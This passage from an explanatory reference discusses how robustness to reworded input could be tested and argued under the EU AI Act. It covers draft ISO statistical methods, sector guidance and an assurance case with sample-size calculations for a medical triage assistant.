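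A separate draft standard, prEN 18282 on cybersecurity, covers deliberate attacks. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) dates it to June 2026. The separation follows Article 15, which distinguishes robustness from cybersecurity, but it is awkward for language models. An attacker and a confused patient could send a model exactly the same words, and the failure would come under cybersecurity for the attacker and robustness for the patient.

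### What the international drafts measure

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC offer more on measurement in their 24029 series, which covers the robustness of neural networks, the family of programs that includes language models. Part 1, a technical report, gives background on existing methods, and Genorma's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24029-1:2023* (2023) records its adoption in Europe in December 2023. According to Genorma's *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2*, Part 2 explains how to select, apply and manage formal methods, which try to prove mathematically that a network has a certain property. Tamponi and colleagues report that Part 2 had not become a European standard when they wrote.

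Part 3, on statistical methods, is the most relevant to tests of restatement. ISO (2025) dated the public draft 8 December 2025, and DIN Media's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) lists it as a draft from February 2026. According to the draft's front page, it is not yet a standard and may change. None of the three parts is a harmonised standard under the AI Act, so following them does not give a presumption of conformity.

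For the recruitment program, the procedure in the Part 3 draft would go roughly as follows:

1. Define the domain, meaning the range of inputs the program is designed for, such as applications in English for office jobs.
2. List the perturbations (changes to the input) that the program should withstand, and justify the list.
3. Set a threshold for each property before testing.
4. Test each perturbation separately where possible, and then in meaningful combinations.
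5. Repeat the tests on fresh data while the program is in use, more often if the risk is high.

The draft sets no numerical limits. The provider must base the threshold on the task, the context and good practice, and the system counts as robust for that property if the result is below the threshold. Setting the threshold beforehand prevents a provider from seeing a 10-point drop and then deciding that 12 points would have been acceptable, but the provider can still choose 12 points at the start.

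The draft describes several ways to get a result, including the drop in performance between normal and unusual conditions and the share of individual tests that the system fails, such as those where its output changes when it should not. These two methods can lead to different conclusions. In the invented test of 100 problems used earlier, accuracy fell by 2 points after restatement, but at least 28 answers changed. With a threshold of 5% for either measure, the model would pass on the drop in performance and fail on the changed answers. The draft suggests that the first method is especially useful for inputs outside the intended domain and the second for inputs inside it, but allows either method in both cases. Some tests of the second kind only check whether two outputs match, so a provider would also have to report accuracy.

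The draft takes its three text examples from CheckList, the software-testing tool described earlier. The first swaps neighbouring characters to imitate typing errors, and the second adds random web addresses to the end of social media posts. The third adds a positive phrase to a text and checks that the system does not become much less confident that the text is positive. None of them rewords a sentence, but rewording would fit the draft's general method, which uses pairs of inputs that differ only in the property under test. A provider could include rewording in its list of perturbations or justify leaving it out.

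The provider can also choose how to define the domain. In the draft's example, a speech recogniser is designed for the German spoken in Germany, so Austrian German is outside its domain. Testing the system on Austrian speakers may be useful, but it doesn't mean that the provider designed it for them. Similarly, the recruitment company could define its domain as applications in standard business English. Poor results on informally worded applications would then not count against the program's robustness within its domain.

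Several other methods in the draft need more access than most companies have. Some involve training the network many times on different parts of the data, and another randomly switches off parts of the network while it runs. A company that rents a language model over the internet can't do either. It can compare answers to two versions of an input, so the performance and failure tests are the most practical part of the draft for it.

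### Robustness of what, and to what

In November 2025, before the robustness standard became a separate project, Tamponi and colleagues argued that the planned standards would be too general to be useful. They first define a model as robust when small changes in input cause small changes in output. To apply this definition, one must decide which changes matter, how small they must be, which outputs should stay stable and how stable. They group these decisions under two questions.

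"Robustness of what" refers to the kind of performance that must stay stable. In a filter that selects videos for children, letting a harmful video through is worse than blocking a harmless one. In a system that detects shoplifters, false alarms may be acceptable if it catches most thieves. The same overall drop in accuracy could therefore be acceptable or dangerous, depending on which kind of mistake became more common.

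"Robustness to what" refers to the changes a system has to withstand. A self-driving car needs protection against deliberate attacks, but those attacks may not matter to an epidemiologist using a model to forecast a virus's spread. Tamponi and colleagues say the relevant changes depend on the use case, the data and the type of model. For text, they list changes to characters, words and sentences, including changes of style. That list covers much of what this reference calls restatement, though they don't discuss whether the altered text keeps its meaning.

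They support the argument by comparing two studies of medical image classifiers, one for kidney cancer and one for tuberculosis. Both used the same general type of neural network and the same measure of accuracy. The kidney study tested its model against deliberate attacks, while the tuberculosis study trained a model on X-rays from a Chinese hospital and tested it on American ones.

This comparison shows that "robust" can mean different things in two similar projects, but it doesn't show that the two systems needed different tests. The studies had different aims, which partly explains why their tests differed. The kidney model was also trained on one collection of images and tested on another, from a German university, so it might have needed a check for differences between hospitals as well.

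The Commission's standardisation request better supports the argument. As Tamponi and colleagues describe it, the request calls for concrete, verifiable specifications, including testing procedures. Where a standard can't cover every purpose, it should at least offer a range of technical options and explain how to apply them. The published and planned robustness texts they reviewed did not meet these requirements. The robustness project has no draft yet, so the criticism still stands, though the eventual standard could resolve it.

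They propose general standards that would set common terms and principles, and standards for each field that would list the perturbations that matter there, with their causes and ways to reduce them. The standards organisations would also run a repository of recommended tests, metrics and benchmarks, which they could update faster than a formal standard. Providers could suggest new methods and share experience from regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try out systems under supervision in close to real conditions.

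For a medical chatbot, the layer for medicine might list "symptoms in the patient's own words" as a perturbation, and the repository might recommend a set of clinician-approved paraphrases. A provider that had tested only typing errors would then find it harder to claim that its testing was complete.

The proposal has some gaps. Methods suggested by providers would be only informative, so using them would probably not give a presumption of conformity. Providers also have an interest in suggesting tests that their own systems pass, and the proposal does not explain in detail how the standards organisations would vet those tests. Tamponi and colleagues want an exhaustive list of perturbations for each field but accept that nobody can identify every risk. No such list could be complete for language, because there is no limit to the ways of wording a question.

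### What regulators ask for in particular sectors

Existing guidance in medicine, banking and aviation is a plausible candidate for the middle layer of this scheme. It is closer to actual uses than Article 15, but it also leaves most decisions about robustness tests to the company.

**Medical devices.** In October 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Health Canada and Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, jointly published ten principles for machine learning in medical devices. One is that tests should show how a device performs in clinically relevant conditions, taking account of the patients, important subgroups, the clinical setting and the inputs. The principles are not binding and set no thresholds. They appeared a year before ChatGPT and do not cover how patients word their questions. In a January 2025 draft, the FDA gave more detail about what manufacturers should submit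 and recommended reporting results for different patient groups.

In the EU, Article 15 will apply to high-risk medical devices from August 2028, but possibly not in full. The Omnibus lets the Commission limit particular requirements for a product if the law for its sector already gives equivalent protection.

**Banking.** The US Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance on model risk, which shaped banks' practice for more than a decade, recommended sensitivity analysis, in which a bank slightly changes a model's inputs and checks that the output stays within an expected range. This works well for numbers. If raising an applicant's income by 1% turns a safe loan into a bad one, the model is probably faulty. A written loan application has no obvious equivalent of a 1% change, and the guidance, written before modern language models, doesn't supply one. In the EU, assessing people's credit is a listed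 high-risk use, so Article 15 will apply to credit assessment systems from December 2027.

**Aviation.** In a non-binding 2024 guidance paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asked applicants to define the conditions in which a component will operate and to check that its behaviour stays stable when inputs vary within them. One of the paper's examples is a camera system that guides a landing. Engineers can measure rain, glare and distance from the runway, but nobody has a comparable scale for unusual wording. Article 15 of the AI Act does not apply directly to aircraft. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes aviation rules. The Omnibus moved machinery to a similar arrangement. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the high-risk requirements will apply to machinery through the machinery law itself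 by August 2028.

**Nuclear power.** The most recent text from these sectors is a consultants' report on nuclear power, which sets no rules. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written by Adelard for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), considers how regulation could safely allow AI in work that affects nuclear material. It explicitly covers language models, which might summarise plant data for operators or help to write safety documents. Adelard is also concerned that commercial software will increasingly contain code written by language models, so a plant could come to depend on a model without anyone there choosing to use one.

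Adelard is more cautious about testing than the ISO draft. The consultants conclude that testing has practical limits because testers can observe only a model's inputs and outputs, and often have no full specification of what the model should do. They also assume that systems will not keep learning in use, since the operator would have to show that every possible later change was safe, which is probably infeasible in most cases.

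They recommend analysing the whole system, including the people and equipment around the model, before the model itself. For example, a language model that summarises alarms might leave one out when an engineer words the request unusually. The operator would then ask what effect the omission could have. If a separate display still shows every alarm, the omission may do little harm, but if staff see only the summary, it could be serious. Staff would also need to know how the model tends to fail, because they may have to notice the mistake themselves.

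This fits how British nuclear regulation already works. An operator presents a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the plant or a change to it is safe, and ONR specialists examine it. More general versions are called assurance cases. A restatement test could supply part of the evidence, but the argument would also have to cover the safeguards around the model.

### The case for leaving the rule general

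The vagueness of Article 15 has some advantages, because the article covers systems as different as a recruitment program and a tumour detector, and any single threshold would suit some of them badly. Suppose the law allowed accuracy to drop by at most 2 percentage points when the input changes. A system that fell from 99% to 96% would fail, while one that fell from 62% to 61% would pass, although the first is far more reliable.

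Numbers and named tests are also hard to update once they are in a law. Moving two dates required an amending regulation, which came only weeks before the rules for the listed uses were due to apply. Benchmarks can become useless much faster than a law can be amended, and naming one in the law would give developers a strong reason to train their models for it.

A general duty can also cover failures that nobody foresaw. If a recruitment program rejected applicants because they described their experience in the first person, an authority could argue that it was not "as resilient as possible", even if no standard mentioned that kind of wording. This would be harder to argue if the law instead required only a fixed list of tests.

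There is a similar case for general standards. Tamponi and colleagues cite a 2024 report in which the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, favours a small number of requirements for all sectors, with special provisions only where strictly necessary. The Centre also expects the general requirements to be clear and prescriptive enough for particular uses. Tamponi and colleagues think these aims are hardly compatible. But a short set of standards is easier to write and maintain, which matters because the standards bodies have already missed their deadlines, and a separate robustness standard for every field would take even longer.

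These arguments are convincing for the law but less so for the standards. A standard can let providers set their own thresholds and still require them to name the changes they tested, explain obvious omissions and report both the drop in performance and the share of answers that changed. The ISO draft already requires providers to document and justify many of these choices. If providers also had to publish them, a buyer could see that one recruitment program had passed a test with reworded applications, while another had passed only a test with typing errors.

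A general rule also works better when someone competent checks how a company has applied it. ONR can set broad goals because its specialists read the safety case and can reject a weak argument. Most providers of systems for the AI Act's listed uses will assess their own systems. Until there is a harmonised standard, they will also choose their own perturbations and thresholds, and an authority may not review those choices until something goes wrong.

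## Whether restatement tests can support a robustness claim

A provider that chooses its own robustness test also has to explain why a good result supports what it says about its system. An assurance case sets out that explanation. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes its three parts. The claim is a true-or-false statement about the system, the evidence is a trustworthy record, such as test results, and the argument is the reasoning that connects the two. If that reasoning is weak, even sound evidence does not support the claim.

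### An assurance case for a triage assistant

Suppose a company has built a triage assistant for a health service's website. Patients type in their symptoms and answer a few follow-up questions, and the assistant advises emergency care, a doctor's appointment or self-care at home. The company rents the language model from another firm and adds its own instructions and some fixed rules, such as one that sends anyone who mentions chest pain to emergency care. The company claims, "Advice does not change when the same symptoms are described differently."

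Read literally, the claim covers every possible description, so one confirmed counterexample refutes it and no finite test can prove it. The company could support a more modest claim that specifies a rate and a group of users, for example that fewer than 1 in 1,000 rewordings by adults writing in English change the advice.

Even a perfect result would not show that the assistant is safe, because an assistant that sent everyone to hospital would never change its advice. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, 25 of the 50 test cases needed immediate emergency care, so that policy would have scored 50%. The company therefore has to show that the advice is right as well as stable, which gives the case several supporting claims:

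| Supporting claim | Main evidence | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The tested descriptions resemble what patients write | A sample of real wording, compared with later messages | The sample includes few people who learned English as adults |
| All versions of a case describe the same symptoms | Independent reviews by clinicians | A rewrite turns "crushing pain" into "discomfort" |
| Advice rarely differs between versions | Restatement results, with repeated runs | The versions come from too few separate cases |
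| The advice is right | Comparison with clinicians' advice at each level of urgency | The assistant sends nearly everyone to hospital |
| Patients use the same system that the company tested | Version records and new tests after updates | The model's owner changes it without notice |
| Staff would notice wrong advice and limit the harm | Monitoring, incident reports and clear warnings to patients | Nobody hears about a patient who stayed at home |

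Restatement results are the main evidence for the third claim. They also provide some evidence for the fourth if clinicians have agreed on the right advice for each case. The first two claims determine whether the results apply to patients, and the last two need other kinds of evidence.

### Why the results are relevant

The company can't know whether anyone will attack its assistant, but patients with the same symptoms will certainly describe them differently. According to Tamponi and colleagues, Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to identify and evaluate foreseeable risks. Variation in how patients describe their symptoms is among the easiest of these risks to foresee.

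Restatement tests can also reveal differences between models that don't show up in ordinary accuracy. The closest published test to the triage example is in *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Ten physicians and five models from 2024 and 2025 made three yes-or-no decisions about each patient: whether the patient could manage at home, whether they needed to see someone in person, and whether they needed a test or referral. GPT-4o rewrote the cases by changing or removing the patient's gender, or by making the tone more colourful or more uncertain. The right answer was the majority view of three physicians who had read the original case.

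On the original cases, GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time and the physicians 90.5%. With the colourful tone, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10.1 points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 15.9. MedGemma-27B had the lowest accuracy on the original cases, but no change lowered it by more than 3.6 points. Accuracy on the original cases alone would not have revealed these differences. However, the tone changes covered only two of the four collections of cases, so part of these drops may be due to harder cases.

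A second analysis avoids that problem by comparing each rewrite with its own original. It also keeps only the cases in which the physicians' majority advice stayed the same after the rewrite. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, over all four kinds of rewrite:

| | Manage at home | See someone in person | Test or referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1.4 |
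| GPT-4o | −2.2 | −6.0 | −2.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −0.7 | −12.5 | −19.5 |
| MedGemma-27B | −3.7 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −4.6 | −2.5 | −3.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −6.9 | −16.3 | −15.6 |

Gourabathina and colleagues selected the cases because the physicians' advice had not changed, so the physicians' row was almost certain to show stability. The models' rows don't have this flaw, and two of the five models lost more than 12 points on two of the decisions. These are net figures, so opposite changes cancel out and the number of patients whose advice changed could be higher.

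Another advantage of restatement tests is that other people can repeat them. An authority with access to the same version of the assistant can run the same descriptions and check the company's figures, which it can't do with an expert's general opinion that the assistant is robust. Critics can use the method too. If a patients' group finds two equivalent messages that reliably get different advice, it has refuted the claim that advice never changes. To refute the more modest claim, the group would have to show that such failures are common.

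### Objections

Restatement tests may matter under Article 15 even if informal wording falls outside its robustness paragraph. That paragraph refers to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and a patient who writes "my chest feels tight" has made no error, so a company's lawyer could reasonably argue that the tests have little to do with the robustness duty. But informal wording would then be part of the system's normal input, and wrong advice in response to it would count against accuracy, which the same article covers. The results may then belong under accuracy rather than robustness in the company's documents.

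A better objection is that the published tests don't resemble the way patients write. A model that can tell who is behind whom in a line of 1,024 people may still miss an emergency in a rambling message about a bad night. Even the triage study used GPT-4o to write the changes in tone, which Gourabathina and colleagues list among its limitations. So the company can't present a published robustness score as evidence about its own patients. It has to collect examples of how they write, which is slower and more expensive but possible.

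The company could also train its model on the test. If it knows the program that generates the variants, it can produce thousands more and train the model on them. Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B showed that a model can score perfectly on the vocabularies it was trained on without becoming much more consistent on a new one. A regulator who tested only the trained vocabularies would think the problem was solved. Keeping the test items secret reduces this risk, but a company that keeps failing and retaking the test will gradually learn what the items are like.

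These objections rule out some uses of restatement tests, such as citing a puzzle benchmark as proof that a medical product complies with the law. They are much weaker against a test that uses patients' own wording, is kept secret, and supports a claim about a stated failure rate.

### How many trials the claim needs

The company can calculate how many descriptions it needs to test. Suppose a trial fails when a reworded description gets different advice from the advice that clinicians agreed for the case. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives

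*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If 3,000 independent trials produce no failures, the company can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000.

Medical researchers use this "rule of three" for side effects that never appeared in a drug trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends first asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for the side effect, how many patients they studied, and for how long. Thoroughness matters here too, because a scoring program that checked only for the words "see a doctor" would miss it if the reply added "some time next month is fine".

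A real assistant will probably fail at least once. With one failure, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/*n*, so 3,000 trials would support a claim that the rate is at most about 0.16%. A claim of at most 1 in 1,000 would need about 4,700 trials.

The larger difficulty is independence. The company might use 300 cases with 10 descriptions of each, which also makes 3,000 trials. But, as with the GSM-Symbolic variants, ten versions of one case carry less information than ten separate cases. A standard correction from survey statistics divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of descriptions per case and ρ is the correlation between results on the same case. With *m* = 10 and an assumed ρ of 0.5,

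3,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 3,000 / 5.5 ≈ 545,

and the upper limit is 3/545, or about 0.55%. That is more than five times the rate the company wanted to claim. The result depends heavily on ρ:

| Correlation within a case | Equivalent number of independent trials | Upper limit on failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 0.1 | 1,579 | 0.19% |
| 0.5 | 545 | 0.55% |
| 1 | 300 | 1.00% |

Writing more descriptions of the same 300 cases would hardly help. At a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number would give no more information than 600 independent trials (300/0.5), so the limit would never fall below 0.5%. To reach 0.1%, the company would need 1,650 cases with ten descriptions each, or 3,000 cases with one reworded description each.

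A test with no failures can't show what the correlation is, because every result is the same. The company would have to estimate it from an earlier version that sometimes failed, or report the limit for several assumed correlations. The correction is also only approximate when failures are this rare.

Published triage studies show how easily repeated answers can be mistaken for independent cases. In *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) asked each of 22 versions of OpenAI's models ten times about each of 45 symptom descriptions that real people had posted online. Only two of the descriptions were emergencies, so a version that got all 20 emergency answers right had been tested on only two emergency patients. Kopka and colleagues warn that the emergency figures may be unreliable. When they count patients instead of answers,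 a result of two out of two has a 95% interval from 16% to 100%.

*Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice* also includes only two emergencies but gives an interval from 98.2% to 100% for its default prompt. About 200 independent answers would produce an interval that narrow. The interval fairly describes how reliably the models answered those two cases, but a reader could easily mistake it for evidence about emergencies in general.

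Any limit the company calculates holds only for the kinds of wording it sampled. If every description came from fluent writers, 3,000 successes would give no assurance about a patient who had just started learning English.

### A test that could support the claim

The wording should come from patients or people like them. The company could show volunteers a film of someone with the symptoms and ask them to write what they would type if the symptoms were their own. The film should contain little speech, so that the volunteers don't copy its words. The company can't simply pair up old messages, since two patients rarely have exactly the same symptoms, but it could compare the volunteers' descriptions with messages from actual patients, used with permission, to see whether the style is similar.

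Clinicians then have to check that the descriptions are equivalent. One volunteer might write "pain in my chest for an hour, going down my left arm", and another "like an elephant on my chest since lunch, and my arm feels weird". The second description adds pressure and leaves out which arm is affected. A clinician might well give both patients the same advice, but Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge that an unchanged recommendation doesn't prove two versions are clinically equivalent. Two clinicians should separately judge whether any relevant fact has changed and what the right advice is, without seeing the assistant's answers.

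Clinicians will reject many of the descriptions. In the audit described earlier, both clinicians considered the answer unchanged for roughly 60% of the edited exam questions. At a similar acceptance rate, the company would need about 5,000 descriptions to end up with 3,000. It should report results on the rejected descriptions separately instead of discarding them, because real patients also leave things out, and the right response to those messages may be a follow-up question.

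Clinicians also disagree about the advice. In the triage study, the three physicians agreed with their own majority 90.5% of the time. If each physician's vote counted towards that majority, as seems likely, they were split on about 28% of decisions. A limit of 1 failure in 1,000 is meaningless for such decisions, so it should apply only to cases on which the clinicians agree.

The limits should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. *Prompt Framing Modulates Safety in Shoulder and Elbow Red-Flag Vignettes* found that about a quarter of a model's responses to cases with warning signs dangerously understated the urgency of the case. A delay in treating an infected joint can cause permanent damage, while an unnecessary visit mostly wastes time and causes worry, though it also takes an appointment that someone else may need. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency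 of general-purpose large language models* points out that a medically correct explanation is still unsafe if it recommends the wrong timing for care.

The company might therefore allow at most 1 in 1,000 rewordings to move a patient out of emergency care, but 1 in 20 to move a patient from self-care to an appointment. If the service gets 100 emergency messages a day, the first limit permits about one dangerous mistake every ten days. The health service has to decide whether that is acceptable, perhaps by comparing it with the mistakes made on its existing telephone line. Lee and colleagues note that such comparisons are common in AI safety cases, but that the existing service may never have been formally certified.

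The company also has to test enough emergencies to support the stricter limit. The rule of three also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains for patients in drug trials. Kopka and colleagues chose the mix of their 45 cases to match what people ask about online, and 2 of the cases were emergencies. A random sample of 3,000 messages with the same mix would include about 133 emergencies. Even with no failures among them, the upper limit for emergencies would be about 2.3%, so the company would need far more emergencies than a random sample contains.

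The company should set these limits before the test and record every attempt. An assistant with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 independent trials without a failure. If the company ran the test ten times with fresh samples and reported only the best result, it would have about a 40% chance of reporting no failures (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

Someone other than the company, perhaps the health service or an independent laboratory, should hold the final test items and keep them secret. The company would still need examples for development, but success on those would not count as evidence for the claim. Once the company has seen detailed results on the final items, they are no longer secret and need replacing.

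The test should cover the whole assistant, since a fault may lie outside the language model. The fixed rule for "chest pain" would flag the first volunteer's message but not the one about an elephant, so the system could give them different advice even if the model understood both equally well. The company's instructions to the model can also affect the advice. In *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice*, changing only the prompt raised the share of self-care cases that models classified correctly from 13.4% to 29.8%. With both alternative prompts, though, a few answers missed an emergency, which never happened with the default prompt. If the assistant asks follow-up questions, the tester needs a script of the patient's answers and should score the final advice.

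Finally, the company has to repeat the test after each update to the model. Kopka and colleagues found no general improvement in accuracy from older to newer models. GPT-5, from 2025, was the only model that missed an emergency. It did so in 2 of 20 answers without reasoning and 3 of 20 with it. These answers concern only two patients, so they are weak evidence that GPT-5 is worse at emergencies, but they are a good reason not to assume that a newer model keeps every strength of the old one.

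Because the company rents its model, the provider could update it without the company knowing. Lee and colleagues treat this as one of the main reasons traditional safety cases don't fit AI systems, since an engineer can normally freeze a design after certifying it. The company's contract should keep the tested version available or require notice of changes. After a small change to its own instructions, the company could run a few hundred trials, enough to detect a large deterioration. For a new model, it would need to repeat the full test to support a claim of 1 in 1,000.

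### What published cases and frameworks include

Some official guidance already recommends parts of this test. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* (Boban, 2025), a framework from a group of software testers across the UK government, distinguishes testing a whole system from evaluating the model inside it. It recommends testing in conditions that reflect real use, setting performance targets at the planning stage, and testing again whenever the model changes. It also recommends metamorphic testing, the method behind restatement tests. Its example is a medical image that should get much the same classification after a 5% change in brightness.

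The framework leaves the choice of tools and much of the detail to each department, and describes itself as neither a checklist nor a rigid standard. CDDO's *How do we test and assure AI in Government?* (2025), the government's own account of the framework, presents it as a shared baseline for departments to adapt. This suits a document that covers everything from simple rules to autonomous agents. But one department could follow it by testing patients' own wording and another by adding small amounts of noise, and their results would support very different claims.

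Published assurance arguments for language models tend to concentrate on attacks. In *Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs*, Momcilovic, Balta and colleagues (2024) present two example cases, one for computer code and one for ordinary language. They define an attack broadly enough to include a harmless user whose input happens to cause an unintended output, but the safeguards in their ordinary-language case are mostly filters against deliberate manipulation. They offer no test results to show how often the filters work. The company Advai also focuses on attacks in its *Robustness Assurance Framework for Guardrail Implementation in Large Language Models (LLMs)*, a case study that the UK government published in December 2023. The case study gives no failure rates, and Advai acknowledges that its measures can't guarantee success.

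*Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) addresses updates more directly. It treats instability after a change as a separate risk, alongside factual errors, harmful advice, privacy, bias and misuse, and recommends rerunning a stored set of prompts after each change. A stored set can reveal problems, but like any fixed test, it becomes less reliable once developers have seen it.

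In England, a supplier of health software already has to write something close to the assurance case in the example. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that the first standard applies to manufacturers and the second to the organisations that use their products. On its *Clinical Safety* page, NHS England asks suppliers for a risk management plan, a clinical safety case report and a hazard log that tracks each hazard from discovery to monitoring. The manufacturer must share its safety case report with the organisation using the product, according to NHS guidance on digital regulation. The triage company could log "different wording lowers the urgency of the advice" as a hazard and cite its restatement results as evidence that the risk is low.

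The current standards date from 2018, and NHS England says they do not adequately address the new risks of AI. All 11 focus groups in its review named important gaps, including AI governance. They also wanted stronger checks on whether organisations comply. Someone competent has to read the documents for those checks to happen, so more documents alone won't be enough. *LLMs as Judges* (2025), a study of automated review, notes that assurance cases can run to several hundred pages and that people still review them mostly by hand.

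A public consultation on revising the standards closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* page. The revision could require suppliers of patient-facing language models to report how many separate cases they tested, who wrote the descriptions, how many of those descriptions clinicians rejected, and how often a rewording lowered the urgency of the advice. These figures would fit on one page of the safety case, and a hospital could use them to compare two products.
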